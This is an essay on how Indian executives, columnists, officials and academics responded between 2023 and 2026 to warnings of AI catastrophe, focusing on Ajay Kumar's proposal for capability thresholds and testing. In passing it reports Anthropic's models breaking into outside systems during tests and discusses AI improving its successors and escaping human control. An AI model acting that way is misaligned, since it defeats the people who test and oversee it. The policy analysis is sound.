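Pankit Desai, co-founder and chief executive of the cybersecurity company Sequretek, doubted that the AI labs calling for a slowdown would stop. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?*, which Rediff carried on 22 September, Das (2026) quoted him as saying that the labs "need to walk the talk". He noted that they were asking for government regulation and more human supervision to stop agents going rogue, and he did not dismiss that fear. But he cited business pressure and said that "if the US stops then maybe China will go ahead". He thought opposing camps distrusted each other too much to reach a worldwide agreement.

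Indian columnists had said in 2023 that nobody could stop AI. Desai added a newer argument, that the companies had no reason to stop because improving AI now takes only money for infrastructure, whereas improving earlier technologies had taken skilled people. This overstates the case, since the labs still compete fiercely for researchers, but it is very close to Amodei's own observation about AI that builds its successors. Amodei saw that development as the reason to slow down, while Desai saw it as a reason why a slowdown would fail.

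Amodei had not asked anyone to stop, so Desai was predicting the failure of a stricter proposal than Amodei's. Desai's point about competition also applies to slowing down, and Russell's account of company heads who fear their own investors supports it. Anthropic's delay in November shows that one company can hold back a little without waiting for China, though six weeks is perhaps too short to show much more.

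Das also passed on advice that many businesses should use cheaper, less capable models for now. An Indian bank or retailer that followed it would save money and be a little less exposed to whatever the frontier models did next.

### A different calculation, and different worries

The Singaporean broadcaster CNA considered what the slowdown debate meant for India, which the first Indian headlines had mostly not addressed. *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), published on 1 October, said in its headline that India "faces a different calculation". It reported analysts' view that India is "not yet pushing the AI frontier", so wider adoption and managing its consequences were the more immediate concern.

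This is a moderate form of the development-first reply. The analysts ranked adoption ahead of extinction without calling extinction impossible, and their phrase "managing its consequences" shows they accepted that adoption has drawbacks. Like Nilekani's version, the reply is more useful for deciding where India should put its effort than for judging how exposed the country is.

Other Indian executives talked constantly about AI that October, but about other dangers. Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of Sarvam, a start-up that builds Indian language models, told students that the country could become a dependency of foreign technology companies. Business Today covered his warning in *India risks becoming a ‘digital colony’ without its own AI foundations* (2026). Raghavan may well be right, but his warning resembles those that Indian critics distrust when they come from Californians, because the head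 of a company was describing a grave danger whose remedy was more of what the company makes.

Nilekani spoke at the Bloomberg New Economy Forum that month. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Not Destroy Jobs, India Can Lead Global AI Adoption* (2026) reported that he dismissed fears of widespread job losses and saw opportunities for IT companies, small businesses and young workers. His tone was lighter than in February, when he said that resentful white-collar workers might cause "the train wreck of AI". The newspaper's summary of the speech does not mention extinction.

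Sridhar Vembu of Zoho had co-signed the Indian open letter of 2023 that warned of "potentially catastrophic" consequences for humanity. On 29 October 2026, IANS reported on a post of his on X under a headline that began "AI risk real", and Prokerala reprinted the report within minutes as *AI risk real but more businesses can afford software engineers now*. But the risk he described was that one person using AI could do the work of ten in "any job performed on the computer". Vembu expected a painful rebalancing of the economy, though he thought that industries that had never been able to afford software engineers might now hire them.

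Vembu's other published doubts about AI that year mainly concerned money and meaning. In June he had agreed with Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, that the boom in data centres might be a bubble. Rediff's *Sridhar Vembu On Why Zoho Won't Chase AI Investment Bubble* (2026) reported that Zoho would stay out of the spending race and spend instead on data curation and compilers, the programs that turn code into instructions for chips. Investors can lose money on a technology that works, so AI could still be dangerous even if the boom is a bubble.

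He had also written that people who take their self-worth from economic value, or from "intellectual pretense (cough)", might find AI a serious challenge. He thought the surviving jobs would include caring for children and the elderly, playing classical music, and farming for the love of it. ThePrint called this "a Dharmic spin on AI doomerism", in an article about how deeply Indian company heads disagree over the future of work. Nithin Kamath of the stockbroker Zerodha had promised that none of his staff would lose their jobs to new technology, and Vijay Shekhar Sharma of the payments company Paytm was enthusiastic about AI. ThePrint could expect its readers to understand "doomerism" as the fear of losing an office job, though in San Francisco the word usually means the belief that AI will kill everyone.

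## The Indian voices that take catastrophic risk seriously, 2023 to 2026

Sridhar Vembu had a larger worry in 2023, when he signed the open letter *India and AI* with Rajiv Kumar and Sharad Sharma. The three wanted countries to agree on "the rules of the game" and invoked a "thus-far-no-further principle", meaning a limit that nobody may pass even if doing so would be profitable. They never said where the limit should be, and much of the letter was about development. Even so, few well-known Indian executives have called AI potentially catastrophic for humanity and asked for a limit on it.

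By October 2026, Vembu was writing about programmers' jobs. By then, a former defence secretary and a philosopher had taken up catastrophic risk from AI, though they disagreed about what the danger was.

### Who signed from India

The Center for AI Safety lists a job and employer for most signatories of its 2023 extinction statement. Three of the several hundred names at the head of the list appear with a recognisably Indian company or university. Alakh Pandey is the founder and chief executive of Physics Wallah, which coaches students for entrance exams. Hema A. Murthy is a retired professor of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, and Shrisha Rao is a professor at IIIT-Bangalore. The Center classes Murthy and Rao as AI scientists.

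Pandey is the only Indian business leader of the three. Those several hundred names include nobody from Infosys, Wipro, Tata Consultancy Services or Zoho, and no Indian politicians. Baburam Bhattarai, a former prime minister of Nepal, did sign.

People of Indian origin who work abroad are easier to find, including Rohin Shah, who led an alignment team at Google DeepMind, Jay Yagnik, a vice-president for AI at Google, and the Yale astrophysicist Priyamvada Natarajan. Shah and Yagnik worked for one of the companies whose heads issued the warnings, so their signatures are evidence of opinion in the Western AI industry. Counting them as Indian support would make the warnings look much better received in India than they were.

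Murthy's and Rao's signatures also reveal little about their views beyond agreement that the risk belongs with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The 22-word sentence they signed did not cover how likely extinction was, how it might happen or what India should do. The signatures do show that Indian AI researchers did not all agree about the risk. B. Ravindran, who teaches at the institute Murthy retired from, told Rediff in September 2026 that there was no "clean path" to extermination.

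It is unclear how many of the more than 30,000 people who signed the pause letter worked in India. The same is true of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the October 2025 call for a ban. When it had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them came from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, highlighted Nobel laureates, religious leaders and national security figures. Because so many members of the public signed, a count of Indian names would be a poor guide to what Indian experts think.

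### Sympathy without a campaign

The columnists Ajit Balakrishnan and Makarand Paranjape had also taken the danger seriously in 2023, but neither proposed a way to limit the most powerful systems.

The trade publication Analytics India Magazine let supporters of the pause letter defend it, but two of those it quoted were Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, and Michael Osborne, a professor at Oxford. Osborne said he had signed because only the big technology companies governed an increasingly powerful technology. Both men had also signed the extinction statement. Like the news reports of 2023, the magazine was sympathetic to the warning but relied on foreigners to explain it.

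Senior Indian officials also met people who held this view. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, held a dialogue in Delhi ahead of one of the AI summits. Stuart Russell attended, as did Robert Trager, the initiative's director and another signatory of the extinction statement. The Indian guests included Ajay Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, and Abhishek Singh, who ran its AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission. Ravindran and Rudra Chaudhuri of Carnegie India also attended. The Indian officials and advisers had a chance to hear the argument from one of its best-known advocates, but attending doesn't mean they found it convincing. Chaudhuri said in December 2025 that India was interested in what AI could do now, and Ravindran's doubts were public by the following September.

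An organised public campaign is harder to find. In August 2026, *Shaastra*, the IIT Madras magazine that had interviewed Yann LeCun in 2024, presented the opposing view in *Pause before you leap*. The article described PauseAI, a movement that the Dutch engineer Joep Meindertsma started in 2023 and that now has chapters in 15 countries. PauseAI wants to prevent the development of highly capable general-purpose systems until people can control them. Matilda da Rui, its head of strategy, told the magazine that people might never regain control once they had lost it.

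In the Indian protests described in the same article, citizens' groups in Mumbai and Visakhapatnam instead objected to proposed data centres because they feared for their water and electricity. If such groups won, they could slow the growth of AI a little, but they would be satisfied if the companies built the centres somewhere with more water.

### September and October 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September brought more Indian writers into the argument. Most who accepted part of the warning were thinking of people misusing AI or foreigners controlling it.

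Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of the start-up Sarvam, warned that rogue actors could exploit increasingly powerful systems. Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks* reported that he wanted India to develop AI faster while strengthening its cybersecurity and regulation. His approach makes sense for cyberattacks, because a defender with good tools can find vulnerabilities before the attacker does. It works less well for an engineered disease, because people would still need to be vaccinated, and hardly at all if the danger is a system that nobody controls. Sarvam would benefit from faster Indian development.

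The Hindi news site Prabhasakshi published a column on 1 October headlined, in translation, "The dangers of mass destruction from AI: controlled command is essential". Its English page title refers to "existential risks", which is stronger than the Hindi *mahavinash*, or great destruction. The summary is about military misuse, which the site said was no longer only theoretical. As an example, it cited Anthropic's report in September that people linked to Houthi-held territory in Yemen had tried to use the company's Claude models to develop guidance and navigation software for rockets and missiles.

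This case is more concrete than most that Indian writers on the subject have offered, and readers can follow it without a theory of machine minds. But a better-guided missile kills people in one place. To cause mass destruction, someone would need a weapon that spreads or multiplies, such as a pathogen, and AI good enough to supply the skills they lack.

Samrat X and Sharma had already warned in Newslaundry that dismissing the danger could itself be catastrophic, whatever the motives of the people describing it.

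G. R. Gopinath, a former army officer who founded the airline Air Deccan, took the warnings seriously. In *Preserving NI in the age of AI*, Gopinath (2026) noted on 21 October that researchers inside the AI companies were among those raising the alarm. "NI" stands for natural intelligence, and his best example is a neighbour's buffaloes, which kept eating his family's banana plants. One night his father and uncles drove the herd 20 kilometres into the forest, and by the next morning the animals had found their way back to the garden. His own fear was that people would surrender their judgement, curiosity and sense of wonder to machines. That would probably make a society worse at noticing that it was losing control, though Gopinath did not make that connection himself.

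### "Ahimsa against extinction"

Ajay Kumar made the fullest Indian case for acting on the extinction warning in *Ahimsa against extinction*, a Business Standard column published on 1 October 2026, the eve of Gandhi's birthday. *Ahimsa* is the principle of non-violence that Gandhi taught. Kumar wrote that humanity could face extinction "perhaps within this decade", and that "few acts could be more violent".

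Kumar joined the Indian Administrative Service, the top tier of the civil service, in 1985 and was defence secretary from August 2019 to October 2022. News On AIR's *Former Defence Secretary Ajay Kumar appointed as UPSC Chairman* (2025) reported his appointment to lead the Union Public Service Commission, which recruits senior officials. *From Assembly to Innovation*, from the University of Central Florida's India Center, says he worked on Aadhaar and UPI before his time at the defence ministry. The centre also describes him as the founder-chairman of a venture fund for start-ups in defence, space and other advanced technologies. The commission has no say over AI policy, and the column gives his own opinion.

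Kumar began with Coxon's warning about self-improving AI. He then named two risks for governments to address: superintelligence itself, and its concentration in just two countries, the United States and China. He doubted that either country would hold back alone, because the other might pull ahead. He thought other countries should not leave the decisions to those two, because the consequences would reach everyone.

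He mainly proposed regulating AI systems by what they can do. The European Union's AI Act, he wrote, mostly sorts systems by how and where people use them. He gave the example of a customer-service system that gains the ability to find and correct errors in an organisation on its own. Its abilities would no longer be low-risk, even though its official use still would be. India could therefore set capability thresholds, with stricter requirements for testing, oversight and deployment above each one. He compared this to the rules for nuclear material and to biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous pathogens.

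A regulator can't enforce thresholds without measuring capabilities, so Kumar wanted the IndiaAI Mission to fund adversarial testing, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He also wanted security research and better ways of assessing autonomous systems, and suggested that Indian start-ups could help. His own work with start-ups may have influenced that suggestion, though somebody would have to build the tools in any case.

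He wanted regulators to have delegated authority to act quickly when a new danger appeared. Aviation is a good model, because an authority that finds a fault can ground every aircraft of that type. His other example, emergency authorisation of drugs, fits less well, because there the regulator acts fast to let people use a medicine sooner, on less evidence than usual.

Finally, he wanted India to help build cooperation among countries outside the US-China axis. They would share information, verify technical claims, agree on common safeguards, and encourage Washington and Beijing to accept principles that apply to everyone.

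Kumar thought AI's advance was unlikely to stop, and he did not ask for a pause. He agreed with supporters of the development-first reply that India's immediate needs were development and productivity, but still concluded that the country "cannot be a bystander", which makes his column a useful answer to them.

### What can India make a frontier lab do?

The United States can order Anthropic to take a model offline, as it did in June, but India has no frontier lab to give orders to. Kumar answered by listing India's assets: 1.45 billion people, diverse data, nearly 17% of global economic growth, influence among developing countries and experience of building digital services for a whole population. He did not explain how these would change an AI lab's decisions in San Francisco. He came closest when he remarked that the size of the European market encourages developers everywhere to take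 Europe's rules into account.

The growth figure overstates India's bargaining power in such a negotiation. It measures India's share of the yearly increase in world output, but a company deciding whether to obey a rule also considers what it would lose now. India produces roughly 4% of the world's output at market exchange rates, while the European Union produces about a sixth. India matters more for its number of users. On a visit in 2025, Sam Altman called it OpenAI's second-largest market. But Indian founders asked him for lower prices during that visit, and a company loses less revenue when it gives up customers who pay little.

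India could still use access to its market to win some concessions from AI labs. If the government refused to let banks, hospitals and ministries use a model until Indian evaluators had tested it, the lab would probably agree, since it would lose a few weeks and some staff time. Dario Amodei had already offered in Delhi to work with India on safety testing. If India instead asked the lab not to train its next model, the lab would almost certainly refuse, because it would have to fall behind every rival to keep one market. Kumar's thresholds mostly require testing, which India could get, but preventing the extinction he described at the start of the column might require a lab to stop training new models.

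An Indian threshold could also apply too late, because it would normally take effect when a company wanted to offer its system in India. By then, the lab would have trained and tested the model and could have used it for its own work. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, and an AI that improves its successors could do so entirely inside the company that built it. Biosafety rules avoid this problem because they govern the laboratory as well as the product. India can apply such rules to laboratories in India, but the frontier labs are elsewhere.

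India's dependence on foreign models further weakens its bargaining position. Nitin Desai's *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (2026), a column published in the same newspaper, Business Standard, two weeks before Kumar's, called for a policy framework to keep the country from depending on others and to retain some control over AI. The more Indian services run on American models, the more a ban on those models would hurt India, so a threat to withdraw from the market would be more credible if the country had alternatives.

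The coalition is a better source of leverage than Kumar's list, mainly because some places outside the United States and China control things that frontier labs can't easily replace, a point Kumar left out. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. If the Dutch and Taiwanese governments restricted supply together, they could slow every frontier lab at once. But both rely on American military support, and India has nothing comparable to withhold. India would have to rely on persuasion, perhaps helped by being a large democracy aligned with neither the United States nor China.

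Kumar's two risks also call for conflicting remedies. The obvious remedy for concentration in two countries is a third country with frontier AI, but another competitor would make the race harder to slow. India faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. It refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that the treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons while denying them to everyone else, and it eventually built its own. Kumar made much the same complaint when he wrote that the United States and China "cannot write the rules for everyone", but his column does not recommend the same solution. In November he wrote another column, on the investment India needs to lead in AI. He thought India should not copy the United States or China, according to the summary on his Business Standard author page.

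If he is right about the date, there is very little time for any of this. Governments took years to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the decade has at most about four years left.

Kumar's plan is a sensible way to protect Indian banks and hospitals from unsafe foreign models, and India could begin it alone. It is a much weaker defence against extinction, because governments and companies that India can only try to persuade would still make the decisive choices. Investing in testing would be worthwhile in either case. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed on limits, each would distrust the other's inspectors, so Indian specialists could do some of the checking, provided China accepted them.

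### Rathore's philosophical case

Aakash Singh Rathore, a philosopher who has taught at Jawaharlal Nehru University and the University of Delhi, published *Will AI Murder Us All?* in August 2026. According to his publisher's summary, Rathore (2026) argues that the greatest dangers come from systems embedded in institutions driven by competition, profit and power, rather than from "rogue AIs". He draws on social psychology to argue that people obey, conform and share out responsibility until nobody feels answerable for the result, and that engineers then build those habits into machines. The harms listed in the summary include automated surveillance, biased algorithms and "unchecked optimization".

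Critics of the extinction warnings also complain about most of those harms. But diluted responsibility matters to the extinction debate too, because it helps explain why people who think their product could kill everyone keep building it. The company heads in Russell's account, who feared their own investors, are an example. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would change little, so they all carry on.

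Rathore proposes an "artificial ethics of care" as a remedy. The ethics of care is a school of moral philosophy that starts from people's relationships and their duties to those who depend on them, rather than from general rules or from adding up benefits. Applied to AI, it would mean designing systems around responsibility and the protection of vulnerable people.

Hindustan Times' *Aakash Singh Rathore* (2026), an interview published on 28 November, has the headline "We are building AI in our worst image". The newspaper's keywords for it include the Great Filter and the orthogonality thesis, two ideas from the extinction debate. The Great Filter is a supposed obstacle that prevents most civilisations from lasting long enough to spread through space, and some writers suspect that the obstacle is dangerous technology. The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind of almost any intelligence could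 have almost any goal, so high intelligence alone would not make a machine kind.

If the orthogonality thesis is true, somebody has to deliberately make the machine care, so Rathore's question about values matters. But a purely philosophical answer won't make a system safe until engineers can reliably give it the aims they choose. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

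Kumar's argument has the opposite weakness, because he described tests, thresholds and a coalition but said little about what a safe system should value. An official could begin drafting rules from his column but would still have to decide what counts as passing the test. Rathore's ethics might help with that decision by directing evaluators' attention to the people least able to protect themselves, but it would not help the official make a foreign company submit to the test.

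### Who has standing to be heard

| Speaker | Main danger | Proposed action | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajiv Kumar, Vembu and Sharma, 2023 | Powerful AI that its makers cannot explain | A global limit and an Indian blueprint | Former policy official, software executive, think-tank co-founder |
| Pandey, Murthy and Rao | Extinction | Make the risk a global priority | Company founder and two AI academics |
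| Pratyush Kumar, September 2026 | Rogue actors with powerful AI | Faster Indian development, cybersecurity and regulation | Co-founder of an AI company |
| Prabhasakshi, October 2026 | Military misuse | Controlled command | Hindi news site |
| Ajay Kumar, October 2026 | Superintelligence and its concentration in two countries | Capability thresholds, testing and a coalition | Former defence secretary |
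| Gopinath, October 2026 | Loss of judgement and curiosity | Preserve natural intelligence | Airline founder |
| Rathore, August and November 2026 | Institutions driven by profit and power | An ethics of care for AI | Philosopher and newspaper columnist |

Ajay Kumar knows how the Indian state makes rules and buys technology, so his views on thresholds and coalitions deserve attention. He knows less about whether AI will soon improve itself beyond human control, and he relied on Coxon for that. Rathore writes a monthly column for Deccan Herald, according to his publisher, Penguin, and can reach people who don't read policy papers. None of the people in the table holds a government post with power over AI.

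Murthy and Rao, the two signatories with the most relevant expertise, contributed only their names to the extinction statement. If either explained in detail how AI could escape human control, Indian readers would have a local technical answer to Ravindran. Neither Kumar nor Rathore is well placed to provide one.
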